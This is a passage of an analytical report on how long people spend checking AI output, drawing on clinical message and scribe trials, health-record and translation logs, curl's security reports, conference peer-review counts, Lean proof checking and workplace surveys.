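| Change in reply time | −5.9%, not significant | +5.1 seconds, not significant |
| Length of replies | +17.9% | Not measured |

The 21.8 percent increase at San Diego (confidence interval 5 to 41 percent) is close to a direct measurement of checking time. Physicians had to read the patient's message with or without AI, so they probably spent the extra time looking at the draft. On a median of 26 seconds, the increase is between five and six seconds.

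Six seconds isn't long enough to read most drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues print one example of 103 words, which would take about 25 seconds to read at four words a second. The average includes messages for which no draft appeared, so physicians probably spent a little longer than six seconds on the drafts they did see. Even so, many must have skimmed the draft before deciding whether to use it, and some will have finished reading it after the click, when the log was already counting their time as reply time.

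The time logged after the click includes both correcting the draft and writing new text. The 103-word draft answered a patient with elbow pain and suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, although the system was not supposed to give clinical advice. The physician kept only the first sentence. She replaced the rest with her own view that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an acute injury, and asked the patient to come in for an exam. The log can show how long she spent on the reply, but not how much of that time she spent finding the problem and how much she spent writing a better answer.

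### Drafts that clinicians leave unused

At Stanford, the average clinician used 20 percent of the available drafts. Clinicians who sent many replies used a smaller share, so the group as a whole used about 1,400 of 9,621 drafts, or 14 to 15 percent. The system produced almost seven drafts for each one used. If clinicians glanced at every draft for six seconds, as the San Diego figures suggest they might, they spent about 40 seconds looking at drafts for each one they used.

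The low rate of use also makes the Stanford result on time less informative than it first seems. If starting from a draft saved 30 seconds of writing, the average saving across all replies would be roughly three to five seconds, because clinicians wrote most replies without a draft. The change in writing time varied so much between clinicians that the average is uncertain by about 12 seconds in either direction. Garcia and colleagues could therefore easily have missed a real decrease or increase in writing time for people who used the drafts.

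The eight pharmacists used drafts most often, 44 percent of the time, and their read time rose by about 50 seconds. People who intend to use a draft may read it more carefully, but with only eight pharmacists the rise could just as well be chance. Gastroenterology nurses also used drafts more than average, and their read times fell.

Clinicians felt better even though the trial found no time saving. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after the trial, the average score for mental load at work fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and they reported less exhaustion. Starting from a polite draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, even if it takes as long. The survey was voluntary and had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may also have contributed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat verification time as a measure of strain.

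### How gaps become minutes

Measuring time from health-record logs requires a rule for counting the gaps between events, as it does with code-review logs. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that used such logs. The studies' definitions differed widely, and only eight studies reported any attempt to validate their measures.

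*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces part of a real log. One health worker's entries run from 2:14:25 to 2:22:23, with gaps of 35, 203, 90, 99 and 51 seconds between them. How much of that time counts as "active" depends on the rule for handling gaps.

| Rule | Active time |
|---|---|
| Count every gap of up to five minutes | 7 min 58 s |
| Count every gap of up to two minutes | 4 min 35 s |
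| Count only gaps under 45 seconds | 35 s |
| Count the first five seconds of each gap | 25 s |

All of these resemble rules in actual use. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* counts gaps of up to five minutes. Epic, whose software both hospitals used for the draft replies, has its own measure, which allows only five seconds without activity. *Correction to* (2022), an amendment to the review by Rule and colleagues, explains that Cerner, another supplier, counts events less than 45 seconds apart. Cerner also counts any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, three clicks or a certain amount of mouse movement. These finer signals can detect activity that the log in the example would miss, so the suppliers' totals would differ less than the table suggests.

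The choice of rule matters more once AI writes the drafts, because the stricter the rule, the more likely it is to count checking as saved time. Suppose a doctor takes four minutes to type a note herself. With AI, she spends two minutes reading a draft, barely touching the mouse, and one minute typing corrections, so she saves one minute. A strict rule would count all four minutes of typing but miss most of the two minutes of reading, so the log would show a saving of nearly three minutes.

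A loose rule for dropping long times can instead count interruptions as reading. Garcia and colleagues dropped only times longer than 3,000 seconds, so a doctor who opened a message and then saw a patient for 40 minutes would add 40 minutes to the read time. If one message in a hundred contained such a break, the mean would rise by about 24 seconds, more than three times the change they were trying to interpret. Keeping the 1.23 percent of read times they removed would have raised the mean by at least 35 seconds. Tai-Seale and colleagues used logarithms of the times, which gives very long gaps less influence.

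Observers can check some of what the logs record. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, people with stopwatches followed 101 patient visits, and their times for events such as logging in and out were within about a minute of the log on average. This supports using logs to measure the length of a visit, but an error of even a few seconds would be too large for timing a six-second look at a draft. Matching the start and end of a period also does not show what the doctor did in between.

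### AI-written notes

AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a clinical note, which the doctor reviews, edits and signs. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a scribe can omit details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent content. The doctor therefore has to do some checking, and the usual measure, time spent in the note, includes it.

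*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA Health. For two months, a third used the AI scribe Nabla, a third used Microsoft's DAX Copilot and a third, the control group, used no scribe. Average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the control group, according to 24x7 Magazine. Subtracting the control group's 18-second drop from Nabla's 41-second drop leaves a saving of 23 seconds. DAX saved 5 seconds compared with the control group, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*, and that could be due to chance.

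*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. After subtracting the non-users' decline, the scribe could account for about 12 of the 30 seconds that users saved. Before-and-after comparisons without a control group probably overstate the saving. One such comparison in the same review, with 12 dermatologists, found a 22 percent reduction.

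Other estimates are larger, partly because they use different units. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* announced a randomised trial in which clinicians spent less time on documentation and reported less burnout. All 66 practitioners eventually got the scribe, at randomly assigned times. Consultant360 gives the reduction as 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, this would be 65 seconds per note, almost three times the saving with Nabla. However, the two trials involved different doctors, clinics and software. UCLA's trial also ran at one medical centre for only two months, which UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* acknowledges as a limitation.

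The trials measure the net effect on documentation well, but none of these figures shows how long doctors spent checking. In the Nabla group, the 3 minutes 49 seconds could be almost all careful reading or almost all typing that the draft left for the doctor. The 23-second reduction in time per note could come from removing three minutes of writing and adding 2 minutes 37 seconds of checking, or from removing 30 seconds of writing and adding 7 seconds of checking.

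*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated consultations to examine the separate parts of a consultation. Documentation took 36.3 percent of the consultation by hand and 11.2 percent with an AI scribe. However, consultations with a scribe were not significantly shorter overall, and doctors also had to review and edit the scribe's notes. Simulation lets researchers observe this review, but doctors may be less careful with an invented patient.

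Doctors may also do some of the checking at another time of day. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors with a scribe spent 73 seconds less on documentation per patient during their shift but 9 seconds more after it, which cancels about an eighth of the saving. Some doctors probably left drafts to review when the department was quieter, though they may instead have postponed other parts of the note.

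Clinicians can also use the time they save on documentation for other work in the health record. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a comparison by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation but only 13.4 minutes less in the health record as a whole. The 2.6-minute difference is within the margin of error. If it is real, adopters spent some of the saved time elsewhere in the record, perhaps looking up test results and comparing them with the draft.

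### Keystrokes and pauses in translation

Translators have corrected machine output for decades, a job they call post-editing. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), the translation scholar Hans Krings divided this effort into three parts. Temporal effort is the time spent. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find an error and decide what to do about it. A log can record the time and the keystrokes, but researchers have to infer the thinking, usually from pauses.

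Translation software makes this easier by dividing a text into segments, usually sentences, which the translator opens and confirms one at a time. Suppose a translator opens a segment and looks at it for 11 seconds without typing. She then takes 3 seconds to replace one word, pauses for another 5 and confirms the segment. The temporal effort is 19 seconds and the technical effort is perhaps eight keystrokes. She presumably spent the 16 seconds when she wasn't typing reading the original and the translation, choosing a better word and checking that it fit.

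This segment would look easy if judged by its keystroke count. Another translator might press 40 keys, with hardly any thought, to restore a long product name that the machine had shortened. Technical effort is therefore a poor measure of checking time, particularly when the machine's errors are rare and subtle, because most of the work is then in finding them.

Researchers usually ignore pauses below a threshold, often about a second, because ordinary typing contains short gaps. A long pause is as ambiguous as a gap in any other log, but its position gives some clue to what the person was doing. A pause before the first edit is mostly checking, with some planning of the correction, while a pause between the last edit and confirmation is more likely to be rechecking.

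Segments that the translator confirms unchanged give the clearest measurement of checking time, because none of the time went to writing or correcting. They show how long it takes to verify text that turns out to be acceptable. Very short times also reveal segments that the translator can't have compared with the original, such as a 30-word sentence confirmed after one second.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of replies to patients drafted by large language models. In real use, clinicians adopted few drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they sent. Results were mixed on whether the drafts saved time. Many of the studies measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final reply.

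Edit distance measures what Krings calls technical effort. The physician who answered the patient with elbow pain cut a 498-character draft to 252 characters, which is a large edit distance, but she may have seen at a glance that the advice was wrong. A reply sent exactly as drafted has an edit distance of zero, whether the physician spent a minute confirming each detail or sent it unread.

### A draft the log can recognise

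These logs differ mainly in how much they record about the draft itself.

| Setting | What the log records | Checking that can be timed | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office applications | Which application is open, when someone reads an email | None separately | Reading, writing and checking |
| AI-written clinical notes | Time in the note | None separately | Reading the draft, correcting it and adding to it |
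| AI-drafted replies to patients | Selecting the message, starting a reply, sending it | Extra read time, compared with clinicians without drafts | Correcting the draft and writing new text |
| Machine translation | Opening a segment, every keystroke, confirming it | Segments confirmed unchanged, pauses before the first edit | Looking things up, interruptions |

Office software could log editing more like translation software does. An assistant that drafts an email could log when the draft appeared, when the worker first changed it and when she sent it, without storing the content. These logs would work less well for a long report, because a worker may insert an AI paragraph, move it, rewrite half of it and return to it the next day. They would also miss checks against a source in another application, unless the employer combined them with a record of application use like the one Vaid and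 Whillans analysed.

Even perfect timing would not show whether the checking was adequate. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes a way to find out. For each consultation at a hospital in Melbourne, the researchers kept the transcript, the AI's uncorrected note and the doctor's final note. Comparing the two notes shows what the doctor changed, and comparing the final note with the transcript can expose errors the doctor missed. If the software also recorded when the doctor opened the draft and when she signed it, researchers could compare how many errors remain after a ten-second check and a two-minute one.

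## Submission and reviewer counts at open-source projects, conferences and journals

Open-source projects, conferences and journals seldom log how long their reviewers spend, but they do count submissions, available reviewers and decisions. Converting these counts into verification time requires an estimate of hours per item, which is often rough. However, the counts cover whole institutions and show both the volume of submissions and the capacity to review them.

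### Security reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and most phones, cars and game consoles contain a copy. Anyone can send the project a report of a suspected security flaw. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimated that about 20 percent of that year's reports were "AI slop", or worthless reports that someone had generated with AI. Only about 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities. In earlier years the share had been above 15 percent, Stenberg wrote later.

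The slop explains only part of this decline. If the other 80 percent of reports had been genuine as often as before, 12 percent of all reports would have been genuine. Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled people whose reports looked human-written, and that researchers had already found the easiest flaws.

Three or four of the seven people on the security team worked on each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. When 15 percent of reports were genuine, the team had to read about seven to find one vulnerability, which would take roughly 10 to 80 hours. At 5 percent, it had to read 20, which would take 30 to 240 hours. The drop from 15 to 5 percent tripled the time needed to find each vulnerability, even if the time spent on each report stayed the same.

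These hours are one maintainer's estimates from a complaint about the workload, so the upper end may be exaggerated. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), also by Stenberg, says that assessing a report takes from hours to several days, but that is probably elapsed time, including waiting for the reporter to answer questions.

The curl project asked people who reported vulnerabilities to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities, and the number of reports dropped.

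The number of reports soon rose again, to more than one a day by May and about ten a day during one week in October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. Invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, as Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* (2026), but AI now plays some part in every report. By April, 15 to 16 percent of reports were genuine again, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts.

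Better reports take longer to check, as Stenberg notes in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). A maintainer needs only one search to dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist. If a report demonstrates a real bug, someone has to work out whether an attacker could use it, and AI tools are still poor at judging that. Even at the 2025 rates of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, 70 reports a week would take 105 to 840 hours, or 15 to 120 hours a week for each member of a team of seven. Most of the team do not work on curl full-time, so they must have spent near the minimum on each report or fallen behind.

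In October the curl project decided that people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the work per report "does not shrink". The work may spread to more people, whose hours would be even harder to count than the security team's. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests and began rejecting more reports of trivial flaws.

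The last change makes the share of valid reports hard to compare over time. In November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for security flaws. The maintainers confirmed 5 (11 percent) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports described real problems (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Some of those 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. One of the other four reports had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

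### Papers, reviewers and invented references

Peer review involves much larger numbers. The fact sheet from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026), a major machine-learning conference, gives submission and reviewer counts for two years. Area chairs oversee the reviewers.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |
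| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | +99% |
| Submissions per reviewer | 0.63 | 0.90 | +42% |

If the average reviewer worked as many hours as the year before, total reviewing time rose by 18 percent and the verification elasticity was about 0.32. The elasticity would be 1 if the average reviewer had worked 42 percent more hours. The counts don't measure hours per reviewer, so they can't show which elasticity is closer to the truth.

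The number of reviewers depends on the source. ICLR's retrospective (2026) reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) treats that figure as the number of active reviewers and distinguishes it from a larger count. Comparing 18,054 with the 18,325 from 2025 would suggest that the pool had shrunk.

A conference can increase its number of reviewers as submissions grow by recruiting authors to review, but ICLR found that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer. ICLR accepted these papers at about half the rate of the others, so they took up a disproportionate share of the time reviewers spent on rejected work.

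Journals have less control over how many reviewers they get, but their editors can reject papers before review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a journal whose submissions rose by 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT. Between 2021 and 2026, the journal received 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. That is only about 1.5 reviews per submission, so the editors presumably rejected many papers without review.

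Invented references give some idea of what reviewers miss, because anyone can look up whether a publication exists. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a field report that found invented references in at least 50 of 300 ICLR submissions. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers without noticing. If one in six of all submissions had invented references, that would be about 3,250 papers. ICLR rejected only 779 for breaking any of its rules, and authors withdrew another 5,042 for various reasons. The 300 papers may not have been typical, or ICLR's own search may have missed many cases.

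*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted papers from the 2025 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. These counts don't show how often reviewers miss such references, because the conference may have rejected the papers in which they noticed one.

If each paper has 50 references and each reference takes a minute to look up, checking them once for every ICLR submission would take about 16,000 hours. It would take more than 63,000 hours if every reviewer checked them. Few reviewers seem to do this, and a review is counted the same whether or not the reviewer checked the references.

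ICLR used software to check references against bibliographic databases and the web. The software also flagged many genuine references, such as those whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a similar search of computing education papers, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented.

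Reviewers may also leave the reading to AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers who were not allowed to use language models said they had used one. A review may therefore have taken a person a day or a few minutes.

As with AI comments on code, someone has to judge whether an AI review is right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how long this takes. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews, an average of 9.5 minutes each. At that rate, a review with ten criticisms takes about an hour and a half to check. The scientists also rated each criticism's importance and the evidence for it, so an editor checking only for correctness might need less time.

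### Authors who may not understand their papers

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 had 1,665, according to STOC. The programme committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member. With 800 submissions, the same committee would have had about 8 per member. Outside reviewers help, but each paper needs more than one reader.

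STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, according to *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC now limits each author to five papers. Its submissions still more than doubled, though they might have grown even more without the limit. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50 and 66 percent. The limit affects only people who would have submitted six or more papers, and much of the growth may come from people who submit one or two.

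The committee also worries that authors can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding the problems or the solutions. It therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

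A reviewer can therefore reject a paper in 20 minutes when checking its proof might have taken days. This may be a sensible use of limited time, particularly as one purpose of the conference is for people to explain their work to each other. But the video tests the author's understanding rather than the proof, which can be wrong even if the author explains it well, or correct even if a nervous author explains it badly.

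### What people still check when a machine checks the proof

A proof checker removes much of this uncertainty. In the language Lean, people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, so nobody has to read the proof, however long, to know that it is valid.

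Someone has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what the mathematicians meant. Suppose they want to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A correct version is "for every number n there is a p such that p is greater than n, and p and p + 2 are both prime." A small slip changes this to "for every number n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime." Choosing p equal to n makes the condition false, so the whole statement is true regardless of any facts about primes, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

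Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean's usual arithmetic for natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar formula may not mean what a reader expects. The checker also has to make sure the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom that assumes the result.

The time a person spends checking depends on the theorem and its definitions, so if AI writes a proof that is ten times as long, the checking time stays about the same. If AI proves ten times as many theorems, people have ten times as many statements to read, unless the theorems share definitions that someone has already checked. The verification elasticity could therefore be close to 0 if output is measured in lines of proof, or close to 1 if it is measured in theorems.

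Understanding the result takes additional time. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true and whether the method works elsewhere, and an accepted proof may not help much with either question. They can postpone this work because the theorem is already safe to use. A log of checking hours would then show time saved, even if someone later has to spend weeks reconstructing the idea to extend it.

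Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, but other AI systems can look for errors in it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe OSVerify, in which one component proposes possible errors and another judges whether each is real and serious. Experts then read only the proofs that pass. The number they read for each valid proof is

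1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − m)),

where p is the share of all proofs that are valid, r is the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and m is the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake. The table uses results for competition problems with m limited to 5 percent, and assumes that one proof in 20 is valid.

| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid proof |
|---|---|---|
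| None | 0% | 20 |
| Votes by an AI model | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 3.1 |

On research-level problems, the version with extra training rejected 62.3 percent of invalid proofs, which would leave experts with 8.5 proofs to read for each valid one. The time experts spend may fall by a smaller percentage than the number of proofs, because the invalid proofs that pass probably contain the best-hidden errors, which take people longest to find.

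### The same hours under different rules

curl and STOC have limited what people can submit, and reviewers have checked some work less closely. ICLR has moved part of the checking to software. All of these can keep the hours manageable while leaving it unclear how much checking the work needed.

Suppose a conference receives 1,600 papers that each need 20 hours of checking, and its reviewers have 16,000 hours in total. Checking every paper would take 32,000 hours, twice what the reviewers have, which is a verification pressure of 2 in the peer-review model by You and colleagues.

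| Response | Hours spent | What happens to the other 16,000 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only 800 submissions | 16,000 | Readers elsewhere do it, or nobody does |
| Spend 10 hours on each paper | 16,000 | Nobody does it |
| Let software reject half the papers | 16,000 | Unnecessary if the software is right |

A log of reviewers' hours would be identical in all three cases.

Work excluded by a limit on submissions can still take people time to check. STOC requires authors to post their papers publicly before submitting them, and anyone who wants to build on a paper that the conference turned away still has to check it. curl considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but another organisation could then have registered the genuine vulnerabilities, and the project would have had to deal with them anyway.

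Less thorough checking is harder to see because the number of reviews stays the same. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, therefore separates how intensely reviewers examine a paper from how long they take. A conference could estimate intensity by planting errors, such as invented references, and counting those that reviewers catch.

Machine checking can reduce the human time needed for verification, but it can also shift some of that time to people whom the institution doesn't count. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors AI feedback before they submit. Among responding authors with theoretical papers at ICML, 35.4 percent said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, according to ICLR (2026). Those hours are verification time if AI helped to write the paper, but authors spend them before the conference's records begin.

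A filter's mistakes can also take a lot of time to find. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are valid, OSVerify with extra training would reject about 850 of the invalid proofs and two or three of the valid ones. Experts would have to read about 150 proofs instead of 1,000, but they would have to read the other 850 to find the valid proofs it had rejected.

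## Surveys that ask workers to recall their hours

Surveys can cover workers whose software keeps no useful log of the time they spend checking AI output, and they supply the best-known figures for time lost to AI's mistakes. But respondents have to estimate that time from memory, and much of it comes in short bursts between other tasks. The surveys also measured different things, so their results are harder to compare than they appear from the headlines.

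### Five headline figures

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), published by Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, reports that workers spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", its word for making AI usable. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* and Mousicos's *Survey* (2026), an article on the technology site Tech.co, give percentages for "rework". Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) describes a poll by the software company Zapier. The coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives their main result.

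| Survey | Headline figure | Time it covers | Who answered | Percentage of what | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | 6.4 hours a week, or 37% | Giving AI context, reviewing its output, debugging, cleaning up | 6,000 computer-based workers in the US, UK and Australia, December 2025 to January 2026 | Time spent with AI | Workplace AI |
| Workday | 37%, or "nearly 40%" | Clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output from other people | 3,200 AI users at large organisations, half of them directors or above, November 2025 | Time saved with AI | Personnel and finance software |
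| Mousicos | 16 minutes an hour, or 26% | Reviewing, editing and fact-checking AI output | 300 owners and executives of small and medium-sized businesses, published April 2026 | Time using AI | Technology journalism |
| Zapier, in Tech Newsday | 4.5 hours a week | Revising or redoing AI output | More than 1,100 US AI users at larger companies, published January 2026 | No percentage | Automation software |
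| BetterUp and Stanford, in Axios | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident | Dealing with a colleague's poor AI-generated work | 1,150 US desk workers, September 2025 | No percentage | Coaching |

### What "botsitting" contains

Workers spend 2.3 of the 6.4 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on everything else, such as cleaning up and switching tools. Hinds and colleagues use "supervising" to mean reading answers to catch mistakes, which counts here as checking. "Debugging" means getting from a faulty answer to a usable one by rewriting the prompt or trying another model, so it is mostly correcting. Checking and correcting therefore take about 3.9 hours a week. The index has no separate figure for watching an agent while it runs.

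Giving the AI context is mostly specifying the task, like the ten minutes the housing analyst spent writing instructions. But people also add context after a bad answer, so some of it may be correction. The 3.9 hours could therefore be slightly less than the time these workers believe they spend.

It is less certain that they really spend that long. If 6.4 hours is 37 percent of the time people spend with AI, the total is about 17 hours a week, including learning the tools and building agents. In ActivTrak's logs, more than half of employees spent only about five minutes a day in AI applications. Those logs don't count checking done in other programs, and the people in the index use AI more than most, with about a third of them working in IT. But these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

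Hinds and colleagues report most of their comparisons as shares of AI time, which suggests that respondents divided up their AI time and the researchers converted the shares into hours. Any error in the 17-hour total would then carry over to the hours for each activity. If people spent 10 hours a week with AI and divided it the same way, checking and correcting would take about 2.3 hours.

Workers in the index say AI automation saves them 11 hours a week, which is also far above other estimates. The U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). A quarter answered less than one hour and 31 percent answered one to two hours, so the typical saving was under two hours. Many of these people would save no time if they spent 3.9 hours a week checking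 and correcting AI output, unless they had already subtracted that time from their answers.

### The same percentage of different things

Glean and Workday both arrived at 37 percent, but the match is a coincidence. Workday calculated

share lost = time spent fixing poor AI output received from others ÷ time saved by using AI oneself.

Respondents chose ranges for both times, and Workday used the middle of each range.

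Suppose Ana saves five hours by using AI and sends Ben a weak report. Ben saves no time himself and spends two hours repairing it, so together they lose 40 percent of the saving. This calculation makes sense for their employer, but it omits the time Ana spent checking the report before she sent it. It also omits any time Ben spent checking AI work that turned out to be fine, because Workday asked only about low-quality output. The 37 percent therefore mainly measures time spent correcting AI work.

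The publicity was less exact. Workday (2026) announced that the lost time included "verifying outputs". Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) and Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026) didn't mention that the faulty output came from other people, so readers could easily have thought that workers lose this time checking their own AI drafts.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference even within one survey. The 3.9 hours from Glean's index can be any of these percentages:

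| Checking and correcting as a share of | Hours in the denominator | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour week | 40 | 10% |
| Time spent with AI | 17 | 23% |
| Time that workers say AI saves | 11 | 35% |

The 23 percent is the closest match for Tech.co's 26 percent, since both are shares of the time people spend with AI. But the headline of Mousicos's article describes the 26 percent as a share of the time AI saves. If someone uses AI for ten hours a week and saves five, 26 percent is 2.6 hours under the definition in the article's text and 1.3 hours under the one in its headline.

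Workday estimates that "highly engaged" employees lose 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output. At 40 hours a week, that is 60 hours a year, or a little over one hour a week. This is about a third of the 3.9 hours in Glean's index, even though Workday's percentage is higher (37 percent, compared with Glean's 23 percent).

Time saved is also the less reliable denominator, since even the developers in METR's first trial, who logged their hours accurately, misjudged it. If Workday's respondents saved half as much time as they believed, the share lost would be 74 percent for the same time spent on fixes.

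A high percentage does not necessarily mean wasted time. Workers who told Hinds and colleagues that AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33 percent for those who reported little benefit. Mousicos likewise found that businesses reporting the largest savings spent more time reviewing. Among those that spent less than five minutes per hour reviewing, 59 percent saved only two hours a week. Checking may make the output usable, or people who overestimate their hours may do so in every answer, which would make large savings and long checks appear together.

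### Two hours per piece of workslop

The BetterUp and Stanford survey covers the work that AI users shift to colleagues by sending them "workslop," or poor AI-generated work. About 40 percent of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. In Glean's index, the average cleanup took 19 to 23 minutes, depending on how much the respondent used AI.

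Memory probably explains part of this difference. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, write that 41 percent of respondents could recall a specific instance that had affected their work. Suppose a worker receives ten poor drafts, fixes nine in 10 minutes each and spends two hours on the last. The average is 21 minutes per draft, but she is likely to remember the two-hour repair instead.

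Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers combined the time with respondents' salaries to get a cost of $186 a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* explains that this is the cost per affected employee. In a company of 10,000 people, 40 percent of whom are affected, the total is about $9 million a year. At an assumed wage of $45 an hour, $186 pays for about four hours, or two incidents a month. Averaged over all employees, that is roughly 23 minutes each per week.

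These numbers fit poorly with another answer from the same survey, in which respondents estimated that 15.4 percent of all the work they received was workslop. If 40 percent of people have two incidents a month, the average employee has 0.8. For 0.8 incidents to be 15.4 percent of the work received, the average employee would have to receive only five or six pieces of work a month, and most office workers receive more. Respondents may have counted any mediocre AI text when they estimated the share, but only serious cases when they recalled an incident.

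The $9 million estimate also counts the full two hours as a loss. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* gives a slightly lower average of 1 hour 51 minutes, which is about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. Most of the recipient's time therefore went to work that somebody had to do anyway. If only the extra 20 minutes count, the annual cost falls to about $1.6 million, plus the cost of the time the sender spent producing the bad version. This lower figure leaves out the unfairness to the recipient and any harm to working relationships.

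By March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford had surveyed nearly 2,300 people in the US, Canada and the UK, and BetterUp still estimated that fixing unhelpful AI output took roughly two hours. The larger sample makes a chance result less likely, but the estimate would still be too high if people mostly remember their worst cases.

### Heavier users

Hinds and colleagues also compared people by the share of their working time that involves AI. Of the results in these surveys, this comparison comes closest to showing whether checking increases as fast as output.

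| | Light use (1–19%) | Moderate use (20–49%) | Heavy use (50% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botsit frequently | 35% | 65% | 74% |
| Admit to any "botshitting" | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| Deliver AI work they couldn't explain | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| Clean up AI work at least weekly | 20% | 30% | 39% |
| Clean up AI work daily | 6% | 8% | 17% |
| Average time per cleanup | 19 minutes | 22 minutes | 23 minutes |
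| Share of their output that AI automates | 11% | 26% | 42% |

Hinds and colleagues define "botshitting" as passing on AI work that one hasn't checked, doesn't understand or couldn't defend, but they also count people who use unapproved tools or blame AI for their own mistakes. Someone who checks every sentence from an unapproved chatbot would therefore be among the 82 percent. The row on work that people couldn't explain is a better guide, and the share it reports more than doubles between light and heavy users. Across all users, 39 percent sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked.

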